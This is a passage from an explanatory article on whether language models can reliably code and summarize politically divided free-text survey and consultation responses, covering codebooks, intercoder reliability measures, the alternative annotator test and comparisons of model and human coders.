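# Can language models be trusted to code and summarize politically divided free-text opinion?

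## How free-text opinion is turned into codes and summaries

An open-ended question asks people to reply in their own words. Polling organizations use such questions in surveys, and governments use them in public consultations, where anyone can comment on a planned policy. Before analysts can count the replies, a person or program usually codes them, assigning each reply to one or more categories, called codes, by following a codebook of written definitions and rules. Analysts then count the codes and summarize what people said. Researchers and civil servants now use large language models for parts of this work. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece.

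### Why ask for people's own words

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked people, in two ways, which one issue mattered most to their vote. Some people heard a list of five issues, and 58% of them chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who heard no list. Hearing the list also made people less likely to name any other issue. Only 8% of them gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who heard no list.

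A closed question works best when the researcher already knows the likely answers. An open question doesn't require that knowledge and avoids suggesting an answer, as Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*. It also lets respondents give their reasons, but these need some caution because people may be rationalizing after the fact, and Pew has found that respondents who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the same considerations in an open one.

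Free-text responses take a long time to read. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a report by Incubator for AI, the government team that builds a tool for analysing them. The team estimates that this work takes hundreds of thousands of hours of civil service time when departments do not pay contractors to do it. Survey researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hudde and Taflinger (2026) note in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* that many existing datasets hold open-ended answers that nobody has analysed. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay published by Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck calls input that governments collect and cannot process "administrative exhaust". If nobody reads the answers, a tally of people for and against may well survive,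 but their reasons and conditions are lost, along with any option that the questionnaire's designers did not think of.

### One answer and two defensible codes

Suppose a town council asks residents what they think about immigration to the area, and one of them writes, "I'm not against migrants, but the town can't cope."

The council first needs a codebook. Haaland and colleagues describe inductive coding, in which the analyst reads the answers until the common themes are clear, and deductive coding, which starts from theory or earlier knowledge. For inductive codes, they advise labels close to the way people talk, such as "fear of making large losses" instead of "a high degree of risk aversion", so the council would write "pressure on local services" rather than "perceived resource threat". Suppose its codebook has four codes for stance (supports, opposes, mixed, unclear) and a longer list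 of codes for reasons.

The reason given here, pressure on local services, is easy to code. The stance is harder, and two coders can disagree about it without either misreading the response. One picks "opposes", because people often put a polite denial before a complaint, the main point comes after the "but", and someone who says the town cannot cope presumably wants fewer arrivals. The other picks "mixed", because the resident says plainly that they are not against migrants and objects to a lack of capacity, which more doctors or school places might fix.

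A rule in the codebook can settle many such cases. Hudde and Taflinger needed one when they asked about 1,400 young Americans why they would or would not date a supporter of the other party. Their "unwilling" codes are only for people who mention no conditions. Anyone who mentions conditions, or both good and bad sides, is coded as "situationally dependent". One sample answer for that code begins "I'm not exactly for it, but if we have common values". The council's coders would still disagree under this rule, because "The town can't cope" is a condition only if the coder adds an unspoken "until it can".

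When many people write the same kind of sentence, the choice of code can change the summary even though the answers stay the same. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 350 are flatly opposed, 300 are in favour, 150 are unclear, and 200 are of the "not against, but" type. If those 200 are coded as "opposes", the table shows 55% opposed, and the summary can open with "A majority of residents oppose immigration to the area." If they are coded as "mixed", opposition is 35%, and the opening might instead read "Residents are divided, and one in five accept migrants but worry about services."

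### What a language model does with a codebook

Careful hand coding starts with a lot of discussion. Haaland and colleagues recommend that coders train together, code the same batch independently and report ambiguous definitions so that the researchers can fix them. Coders should not know the hypothesis. Ideally, two people code every answer and a third resolves the differences.

With a language model, most of that conversation has to fit into the prompt, the text that the researcher sends to the model. In *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) describe using a typical prompt in late 2024 to code German answers to the question of why people take part in a survey. They tested GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. They told the model to act as a survey expert, listed 22 categories, and asked for exactly one category per answer, with a best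 guess in hard cases and no explanation. They sent each answer separately and shuffled the categories every time, because the order of the categories can affect the result.

The model breaks the whole prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The codebook and the resident's sentence both shift those probabilities and so affect which code the model outputs. If it outputs "mixed" after giving "mixed" 55% and "opposes" 40%, the spreadsheet won't show how close the two were. Hudde and Taflinger therefore asked for an uncertainty rating from 0 to 2 with each code. Researchers can also set a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This makes the output nearly repeatable. In Hudde and Taflinger's runs in early 2026, more than 99% of the answers got the same code again.

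Small instructions in the prompt affect how answers are coded. If the prompt demanded exactly one category, the council would have to choose between recording the resident's stance and recording the reason. Telling the model to "make your best guess" discourages it from using the code "unclear". Hudde and Taflinger allowed several codes per answer but banned combinations from different groups, so no respondent could be coded as both willing and unwilling.

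Before language models, the usual way to automate coding was to train a classifier. Researchers hand-code a large set of answers, and an algorithm learns which patterns of words go with which code. Von der Heyde and colleagues report that an earlier team trained one on 5,000 coded responses to the German survey question. Such a classifier learns from the labelled examples alone, without the codes' definitions, so it can return only codes that occur in those examples. If the council decides to split "mixed" in two, someone has to label the examples again, whereas with a prompted model, editing the codebook is enough. A prompted model also draws on associations from its training text, which help with slang and bad spelling but are also one way a political slant could get in.

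Researchers often combine the two approaches. Hudde and Taflinger tried adding 200 hand-coded answers to the prompt. Von der Heyde and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 4,048 coded responses.

### Applying codes, inventing them and summarizing

People now use models to draft a codebook as well as to apply a finished one. Consult, the British government's tool, first generates a list of themes from the responses to each question. The policy team then adds, edits or removes themes and signs off the list. Next, a language model maps every response to one or more of the approved themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears. Officials read the counts and the original responses on the dashboard and write up the findings, though a model can also do the write-up.

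These jobs can go wrong in different ways, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. If the approved list has no theme for pressure on services, even a perfect coder cannot record the resident's point. In its 2025 trial on a consultation about disability benefits, the Incubator for AI gave its human reviewers a "none of the above" option, partly to catch such gaps, but the tool did not have that option. Haaland and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which two researchers had a language model draw up a coding scheme for interviews about why people do not own shares. The scheme looked reasonable at first, but a close reading of the transcripts produced a much richer one.

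A written summary is even harder to check, because it has no row for each answer. "Residents raised concerns about the impact of immigration on services" is true of the invented answer, but it leaves out the half in which the resident says they are not against migrants. Noveck argues that condensing public input is never neutral, because each step determines what an institution sees.

Some of this work happens outside purpose-built tools. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes officials who paste a consultation response into a chat window and others who run a script over an entire archive. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared four ways of using models on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. Those texts were official documents rather than public opinion, but a council analyzing consultation responses has to make the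 same kind of choice.

### Counting right and wrong codes

Reliability, or more exactly intercoder reliability, is the degree to which independent coders assign the same codes to the same answers. Validity is whether the codes capture what they are meant to capture. Coding can be reliable without being valid. If every coder in the council's office files "not against, but" answers under "opposes", reliability is excellent, but validity is poor if most of those residents would happily accept more migrants once a second clinic opened.

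Researchers score a model by comparing its codes with a set of human ones, called the benchmark codes. Haaland and colleagues warn that human codes can be biased even when the coders agree with each other, and the Incubator for AI concedes in a footnote that nothing makes a reviewer's label "correct".

Here is how a model might do on the code "mixed" for the 1,000 invented answers, with benchmark codes that put the 200 "not against, but" answers there:

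| | Benchmark: mixed | Benchmark: any other code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: mixed | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Model: any other code | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

- **Prevalence** is the share of all answers that belong to the category: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- **Recall** is the share of the answers belonging there that the model found: 140 of 200, or 70%.
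- **Specificity** is the share of the other answers that the model kept out: 760 of 800, or 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's "mixed" answers that really are mixed: 140 of 180, or about 78%.

Many studies combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.74 here.

The model and the benchmark agree on 900 of the 1,000 answers, but a coder who never used "mixed" would agree on 800, which is why researchers prefer measures that correct for chance. The published share of mixed answers would be 18%, close to the true 20%, because the 60 misses and the 40 wrong additions partly cancel out. However, anyone who then studied the 180 people coded as mixed would have a group in which more than one in five did not belong.

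### Why political division makes coding harder

Answers about immigration are harder to code than complaints about bin collection, largely because so much of their meaning depends on context. A resident who writes "Great, another hotel full, just what we needed" is objecting sarcastically. This is obvious to a coder who knows about the local row over housing asylum seekers in hotels, but a coder who takes the words literally will miss it. Slogans such as "Secure the border" cause a different problem. They show roughly which side the writer is on but give no reason, so the coder may be tempted to fill in the reasons that people on that side usually give.

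Both sides also use some of the same words. "The system is broken" could come from someone who wants faster deportations or from someone who wants refugees approved faster. Hudde and Taflinger's survey asked Democrats about dating Republicans and Republicans about dating Democrats, so a remark about different values could come from either camp. The ambiguity didn't matter there because both camps' remarks belonged under the same code. The council needs opposite codes for its two writers, but a coder can't tell from the sentence alone which code applies. Knowing which party each resident votes for would help, but the coder might then code the party instead of the answer.

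Some responses only imply a stance. One of Hudde and Taflinger's respondents wrote "They don't believe in healthcare, gun control" but didn't mention dating. The researchers coded this as unwillingness to date because of differing values, which is surely right, but they had to infer the unwillingness.

The names of the codes can be slanted too. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Wording that affects respondents this much probably also affects people who read a table of codes or a summary.

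For any model that does this work, we need to ask whether its codes and summaries are as good as those of human coders. We also need to ask whether its errors are spread evenly across political sides, and between common views and minority views, meaning opinions or reasons that few respondents gave.

A good answer to the first question does not guarantee a good answer to the second. Suppose that half of the 200 mixed answers in the table came from supporters of a left-wing party and half from supporters of a right-wing one, and that the model missed 10 on the left and 50 on the right. Recall would be 90% for one group and 50% for the other. The table would not show this difference, known as differential error, and the council would conclude that right-wing residents hold mixed views far less often than they do. A check can also fail to detect errors in coding minority views. When the Incubator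 for AI tested whether Consult's coding changed the ranking of themes, it reasonably left out every theme with fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because tiny changes in count could change the ranks of rare themes. A tool could miss most of the people who gave a reason that rare without affecting the result of the check.

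## Measuring agreement between coders

To judge a model's codes, the council first needs to know how closely two people would agree on the same answers. Suppose coders A and B each read the same 200 answers and decide whether each answer fits a common code, "pressure on local services", and whether it fits a rare one, "family reunion", which covers residents who want relatives abroad to be able to join them.

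| | Pressure on services | Family reunion |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 80 | 5 |
| Both say no | 80 | 175 |
| Only A says yes | 20 | 10 |
| Only B says yes | 20 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The coders agree more often about family reunion, yet kappa and alpha are less than half as high.

### Three formulas

Percentage agreement is the number of answers on which the coders agree, divided by the total number of answers. It does not correct for chance, so two people who tossed coins instead of reading the answers would still agree about half the time.

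Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce between two coders:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement we would expect if each coder said yes as often as they actually did, but to answers picked at random. For pressure on services, A and B each say yes to half of the answers. By chance they would both say yes 25% of the time and both say no 25% of the time, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For family reunion, each says yes to only 7.5% of the answers. Pe is then 0.075² + 0.925², or about 0.861, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 0.28.

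Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated by pooling all the coders' decisions. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short form for two coders and a yes/no code: α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁). Here n is the number of decisions (400, because two people coded 200 answers), d is the number of answers on which the coders differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of no and yes decisions. For the services code, α is 1 − 399 × 40 / (200 × 200) = 0.601, and for family reunion it is 1 − 399 × 20 / (370 × 30) = 0.281.

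Alpha is almost the same as kappa here, but it also works with more than two coders, missing data and ordered categories. If the stance codes run from "supports" through "mixed" to "opposes", researchers can count a confusion between neighbouring codes as a smaller error than one between the extremes. This choice affects alpha. For one set of codes from four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 when the categories are treated as unordered, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

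None of these measures shows which way the coders differ. Suppose A said yes and B said no in all 40 disagreements about pressure on services. A would report that 60% of the answers mention services, and B would report 40%. Percentage agreement would still be 80% and alpha 0.60. Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.62, because coders with different rates agree less often by chance. If A were a model and B a person, their published figures could differ by 20 points despite a respectable kappa.

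### Why rare views score badly

Coder A and coder B each put 15 answers under family reunion, but only five were the same answers. Their percentage agreement is still high, at 90%, because 175 answers obviously have nothing to do with relatives abroad. If B had never used the code, agreement would have risen to 92.5% and kappa would have fallen to zero. A model's accuracy is its percentage agreement with the benchmark codes, so a model could score 92.5% on a code this rare without ever finding the view.

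Real political texts show the same pattern. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recoded texts from published studies. On average, any two of them agreed on 90% of texts about commercial issues but only 72% of texts about gun control. Alpha was still slightly lower for commercial issues (0.37, compared with 0.41 for gun control) because few of those texts belonged in the category.

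Kappa can be lower for rare views even when coders are just as good at identifying them. Suppose two coders each find 90% of the answers that belong to a code and exclude 95% of those that don't, and their mistakes are independent. If half of all answers belong to the code, the coders agree on 86% of answers and kappa is 0.72. If 5% belong, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.41. This is a good reason not to compare kappas between common and rare codes as if they measured skill. The lower kappa still reflects a real problem with the data, because only about half of the answers each coder assigns to the rare code belong there, compared with about 95% for the common code.

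Small numbers also make kappa less precise. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.71 for pressure on services, and from about −0.02 to 0.58 for family reunion. If the coders discussed four of their disagreements about family reunion (two where only the first coder had said yes and two where only the second had) and settled on yes for all four, kappa would rise from 0.28 to 0.49. The same change for pressure on services would raise it only from 0.60 to 0.64.

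*Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for ATLAS.ti, a program that researchers use for coding, recommends as a rule of thumb that each code occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. The family reunion code would yield about one chance agreement in 200 answers, so the council would need nearly 900 answers.

### How high is high enough?

Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* advises researchers to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. The other common standard is a set of labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text hosted by the University of York, reprints them: agreement is "poor" below zero, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above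 that.

These cutoffs are arbitrary, as Landis and Koch conceded about their own. A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on their scale but too low even for tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. If A and B had agreed on one more answer about pressure on services, kappa would have been 0.61 and the label "substantial" instead of "moderate". The York text also gives a later version of the scale, in which everything up to 0.20 is "poor", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. A council that only wants to know its residents' three or four biggest concerns can accept an alpha of 0.65, but even 0.80 may not be enough if it wants to report a small difference between the supporters of two parties.

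Political science doesn't seem to have an agreed minimum for reliability. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, notes that content analysts often underreport reliability or use overly permissive measures. Nakamura and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what gets through peer review. They coded one concept from each of 14 published political science studies, and their alpha reached 0.667 for three of them and 0.80 for one. They had no training and reconstructed the codebooks from the articles, so the original teams may well have done better. But training doesn't guarantee high agreement. In a published dataset of climate news articles, four extensively trained coders with backgrounds in social and political science reached only 0.57 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several coders.

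### Four comparisons that look alike

Researchers use the same formulas to measure agreement between two people, a person and a model, two models, or two runs of one model. A statement such as "reliability was 0.85" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pair it describes.

Comparing two people's codes shows whether the codebook and the answers are clear enough for independent readers to choose the same code. Independence matters because coders who settle hard cases together will agree more often afterwards, partly through shared habits that aren't in the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues left out such discussions in their recoding so that the people had only the instructions the models had.

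Agreement between a model and a human coder measures how closely the model's codes match one person's reading of what the respondents meant. Interpreting it requires knowing how well two human coders agree with each other. A kappa of 0.60 between the model and coder A is disappointing if coders A and B reach 0.85, but about as good as can be expected if A and B also reach 0.60. The human comparison is still needed when the model is scored against the majority code of several people. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority, so even a human coder would not get a perfect score.

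Haman's benchmark compares models with other models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 1,000 social media posts about academic research, and those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 sorted the posts into five categories. Haman kept a label only if all three models agreed, and checked the final labels by hand. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of them. The benchmark is useful for finding weak models. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, matched only 4% of the labels on the hardest sarcastic posts. But the unanimity rule removes the posts on which the three models disagreed, which are the ones a researcher would worry about. Haman therefore limits the results to clearly classifiable cases.

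Running one model twice measures only its stability, and Hudde and Taflinger's figure of more than 99% identical codes comes from this kind of test. Stability is still worth checking, since Haman cites earlier work in which repeated runs or small changes to the prompt lowered reliability below the usual thresholds.

High agreement between two runs of a model, or between two models, is only weak evidence that the codes are right. A second run will repeat the model's wrong codes, and another company's model may repeat them too if it was trained on much of the same text. Low agreement in either comparison is still a warning sign. Two people can also share a misreading, but they can draw on knowledge of the town that the models lack.

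Combining model-to-model and model-to-person comparisons in one alpha can inflate the published figure. Suppose that in the services example A is a model, B is a person, and their alpha is 0.60. A researcher runs the model a second time, gets identical codes and enters the second run as a third coder. Alpha rises to 0.73, above Krippendorff's lower threshold, although the model and the person still disagree about the same 40 answers. With five identical runs and one person, alpha is 0.87, above the higher threshold.

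### The alternative annotator test

None of this settles whether the council may let the model replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. ("Annotator" is another word for coder.) It works as follows for codes such as the council's:

1. At least three people code the same random sample of answers, and so does the model. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 answers are usually enough.
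2. The researchers set one person aside, say coder C. For each answer, they work out what share of the remaining people chose the model's code, and what share chose C's code.
3. They count how often the model's share is at least as high as C's, and how often C's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
4. They use a t-test, a standard check on whether an average difference could be due to chance, to see if the model's rate is higher than C's rate minus an allowance called ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay.
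5. They repeat this with each person set aside in turn and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose coders A and B and the model all code the answer from the resident who is "not against migrants, but" as "mixed", while coder C codes it as "opposes". If we set C aside, the model matches both remaining coders and C matches neither, so the model wins. If we set A aside, the model and A each match one of the two remaining coders, so they tie.

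Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, though often only on some aspects of the task. On the climate news articles, the dataset closest to political coding, GPT-4o beat all four trained coders with an allowance of 0.15.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the size of the allowance, ε. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues say researchers may choose any value they can reasonably justify, so a report that a model "passed" means little without the value of ε.

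Because there is no answer key, the test also treats the human coders' collective judgment as the truth, and by default it counts each person's codes equally. If the coders are careless, the test is easier for the model to pass, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report agreement among the coders alongside the result. If the coders all make the same mistake, a model that repeats it will get credit for the mistake.

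The basic test has a serious flaw, which is that a model can pass without ever detecting a rare view. Suppose a third person codes family reunion about as A and B did, and a model never uses the code. The model can do worse than a person only on answers that all three people put under family reunion. These make up at most five of the 200 answers, or 2.5%, which is well within even the smallest suggested allowance, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In one of their datasets, 89% of the majority scores were a 5, and a model that always answered "5" would have passed. They propose weighting each answer by how rare its majority code is, so that all codes count equally. This fixes the bias but makes the results less precise. If five of 200 answers have "yes" as their majority code, the weighted sample gives only about as much precision as 20 equally weighted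 answers.

### What the test leaves out about political groups

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for codes like these, the ideal model under their test always matches the majority of the coders. This is reasonable if the dissenting coder has made a mistake, but less reasonable if A and B are on the left, C is on the right, and C reads "the town can't cope" differently because C hears it from neighbours every week. The model can get a perfect score even if its code differs from C's every time C disagrees with A and B. Calderon and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as giving more weight to coders from a minority group, but researchers then have to decide beforehand whose reading to protect.

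The standard test also doesn't take the respondents' politics into account. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a model missed 50 of the 100 mixed answers from right-wing residents and only 10 of the 100 from left-wing residents. Those 50 misses are 5% of all the answers, so they could lower the model's result by at most five percentage points in the comparison with any one coder, and the test allows a shortfall of at least ten. Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test in each domain for models that will work in several, with one correction across all the tests. The council could do the same for each party's supporters if it had enough coded answers from each group.

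Omar and colleagues, who include all three people who developed the original test, have since built a version for cases where different people code different answers. The new version repeatedly draws three human codes per answer, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether alpha drops by more than a set margin. Their tests covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the combinations tested with a standard prompt and in 47% with each model's best prompt.

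They also ran the test separately for groups of coders, using a dataset in which people of different ages, education levels, genders and races had judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when all the coders were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of the 13 groups. The other three failed among Latino coders, so a model can pass on the pooled coders and still fail for one group. The result doesn't show how models would fare with coders from rival parties, because the groups were demographic and the coders were judging safety.

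## How model coding compares with human coding of survey answers

The British Election Study regularly asks a large online panel to name the single most important issue facing the country. Since 2014, coders have sorted more than 657,000 of the replies into categories such as "europe" and "coronavirus". *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?* (Mellon, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) used these codes in an early comparison of models with people. The researchers gave models from 2023 a list of 50 categories and counted how often each model's choice matched the original coder's. A team member with one hour of training coded 1,000 answers from each test set in the same way. On a typical batch, the best model, Claude 1.3, matched the original coder 93.9% of the time, and the team member did so 94.7% of the time.

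This near tie is largely due to repeated answers. The test contained 81,266 answers but only 14,923 different ones, because many people type the same word or two. On answers that nobody had given in earlier years, the second human coder matched the original coder 88.6% of the time and Claude 1.3 matched 80.9% of the time. When the team merged the 50 categories into 13 broad ones, the gap on these new answers shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 3.2, which means that many of the model's extra errors came from confusing related issues.

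Coding differed more between models than between Claude 1.3 and a person. Llama 2 matched the original coder on only 51% of answers in a typical batch. The team considered 29 models but could systematically test only six.

Mellon and colleagues suggest that their question may be a best case for model coding, since the issues on most people's minds also appear often in the text that models learn from. The question also avoids most of what makes divided opinion hard to code, because the answer "immigration" gets the same code whether the writer wants more of it or less.

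### Dating across party lines

The survey by Hudde and Taflinger is a harder test and closer to what a council would need, because its codes record both a stance and a reason. In it, 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 wrote about dating a supporter of the other party, typically in about 11 words. Two master's students and eight models coded every answer using the same two pages of instructions and 15 codes. A coder was counted as correct on an answer only if their full list of codes matched the benchmark.

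The students reached kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 against the benchmark, and 0.60 with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 against the benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.71. GPT-5.2 also clearly outperformed the students. Mistral Large 3 scored slightly higher than they did, but the difference could be due to chance. The small models, GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, did considerably worse than the students. Opus coded the whole survey for $1.70, so there is little reason to use a smaller model to save money.

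Hudde and Taflinger created the benchmark themselves. They developed the codes while reading these same answers and settled their disagreements by discussion. A kappa of 0.72 therefore means that Opus followed their reading more closely than two students did. The researchers accept that another team might have drawn the boundaries between codes differently.

They also split the answers by difficulty. Both students matched the benchmark on 55.6% of the answers, and the models nearly always matched it on these too. On the other 44.4%, where at least one student differed from the benchmark, the models also differed from it more often. People and models evidently have trouble with many of the same answers. The split can't show whether the students or the models code the easy answers better, because the students' score on those is perfect by definition.

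On individual codes, none of the three best models did much worse than both students. This is encouraging for rare views, but the rarest code covered only 1.2% of the answers, or about 17 people, and a comparison that small can miss a large difference.

Researchers usually want to use codes as a variable in further analysis, and Hudde and Taflinger also tested the codes in this use. In an experiment earlier in the survey, the same respondents had rated fictional dating profiles, some of which named a party. Respondents whom the researchers coded as unwilling to date across party lines reacted strongly against profiles from the other party. Those coded as "situationally dependent" reacted moderately, and those coded as willing hardly reacted. The estimates were almost identical when the team replaced its own codes with those of the students or the models, including models with mediocre kappas.

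This is a good result, but the test was lenient. It used only the four broad groups (unwilling, situationally dependent, willing and other), so a model could often confuse "different values" with "expected conflict" without changing the estimates. A study of why people refuse to date across party lines would depend on that distinction.

Hudde and Taflinger report accuracy by model, difficulty and code, but not by the respondent's party. They could have done so, since their analysis of the experiment covered 1,060 people who lean towards one party or the other. In their codebook, the examples of negative views of the other party that mention a policy are all complaints about hostility to LGBTQ people, which Democrats are more likely to make about Republicans than the reverse. A human or model coder might therefore recognize these complaints more readily than comparable ones from Republicans.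 Nobody knows whether this happened, but someone could check using the team's published data.

### Coded examples and model size

Hudde and Taflinger also ran each model with 200 hand-coded answers in the prompt and scored it on the remaining 1,219. Every model improved except GPT-5 nano, which had already been the weakest. With the examples, some simpler models beat more advanced ones that had none. The gains were largest on ambiguous answers and on the codes where a model had done poorly, probably because the examples show how the researchers treat borderline cases that the two pages of rules don't cover. The students never received these 200 answers, so the fair comparison between students and models is the one without examples.

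In *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), the journal version of the German study described earlier, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues tried four levels of help. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 22 categories, which counts rare and common categories equally.

| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.2 3B |
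|---|---|---|---|
| Category names | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Names and descriptions | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| One coded example per category | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning on 4,048 coded answers | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |

A few examples helped the two small models a great deal and GPT-4o very little. Fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-4o, but a team that has already coded 4,000 answers by hand could train a classifier instead. An earlier team's classifier, trained on the same survey, had a median F1 of 0.83 across the categories, compared with 0.72 for the best model without fine-tuning and 0.88 for the fine-tuned one. Von der Heyde and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not yet deliver the labour savings that make language models attractive.

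Writing better category definitions takes less work than coding thousands of examples. According to the documentation for *CatLLM* (2026), a free software package for coding survey answers, detailed category descriptions help most. For instance, "Job change" becomes a sentence that says whether retirement and transfers count. In the developer's tests, adding a handful of coded examples helped little or not at all, and asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Asking it to check its own work lowered accuracy, mainly because it withdrew correct codes.

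### Missing codes and extra codes

The German results varied widely by category. All three models scored around 0.9 on the three most common reasons for taking part in the survey (payment, interest and fun). GPT-4o scored below 0.2 on each of the next two most common categories, "no reason" and "other", even with an example of each in the prompt. Among the remaining categories, scores tended to be lower for the rarer ones.

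Much of the trouble with "no reason" arose because the human coders used this category for answers such as "don't know", "xxx" and "???". GPT-4o often treated these as if there were no answer to code, and it failed to return a single valid category for more than 60% of them. Fine-tuning raised the score for each of the lowest-scoring categories to about 0.7 or more.

Losing such answers can change a political finding. In the council's invented survey, 350 of 1,000 residents opposed immigration and 150 gave unclear answers. If a model returned nothing for the unclear answers and the council calculated percentages from the rest, reported opposition would rise from 35% to 41%.

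Models tend to assign too many codes when they may give an answer more than one. In *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding*, Soria (2026) tested 21 models on four survey questions to choose the default settings for the CatLLM package. All of them over-coded, with precision 40 to 50 percentage points below recall, and the pattern held on two other datasets, one of them political. The package's documentation nevertheless advertises 98% accuracy. High accuracy and low precision can occur together when few answers belong to a code. If 20 of 1,000 answers belong to a code, and a model finds 19 of them but wrongly adds 19 others, it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 98%. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is only 50%, and the view's published share is 3.8% instead of 2%.

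In *High Agreement, Different Stories*, Soria (2026) had eight models code 3,200 answers from a study of people's social networks in California. For any one category, the models agreed with the human consensus on 82% to 97% of answers. However, even the best model reproduced the full set of human codes for fewer than 60% of answers, and on average the models assigned 67% more categories per answer than people did. The models' ranking of themes was fairly similar to the human ranking (correlation 0.75). Differences between demographic groups were less reliable, since even the top models agreed with the human codes on the direction of only about 80% of them.

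The models also agreed less with the human codes for some demographic groups than for others. Some groups gave longer, less clear or more unusual answers, which explained part of the gap, but part remained after Soria controlled for this. An earlier study of the same survey, *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models*, found little demographic variation with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and two open models. Neither result shows whether agreement differs between parties.

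CatLLM's defaults are meant to reduce over-coding. They include definitions that state what each category excludes, an "other" category, and a rule that a code counts only if several models all assign it. Under this rule, groups of cheap open models did better than the best single commercial model. But the rule can also remove minority views, because the code for an unusual reason is dropped if even one of the models doesn't assign it.

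A model's extra codes are mistakes only if the human codes were complete, and they may not have been. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool. Overlap was the number of codes two coders shared on a message, divided by the number that either of them used. It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would normally be taken as evidence that the models coded worse. But an education researcher who had taken no part in the coding also compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. When the researcher had a preference between a person's codes and a model's, it was for the person's 51.5% of the time.

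Results differed widely between models. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of decisive comparisons, which is within the range of chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%. For 12 codes, the models used the code more often than people did and the judge tended to side with the models, so the human coders had apparently used those codes too rarely. These results come from one judge, and another expert might have sided with the human coders. Still, they are a reason not to treat every disagreement with human codes as a model error. Human coders would have to miss a great many codes to explain a 40-point gap between precision and recall, though, so most of the over-coding that Soria found is probably real.

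### Answers that go against the question

Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* describes a much worse result. In summer 2025 the firm, which runs opinion surveys, gave Claude Opus 4 a spreadsheet of 1,166 Texans' answers about what was going well with their local public schools. The firm's analysts had already sorted the answers into 45 categories, with two coders agreeing on every code. For 71% of the answers, at least one of the model's codes differed from theirs.

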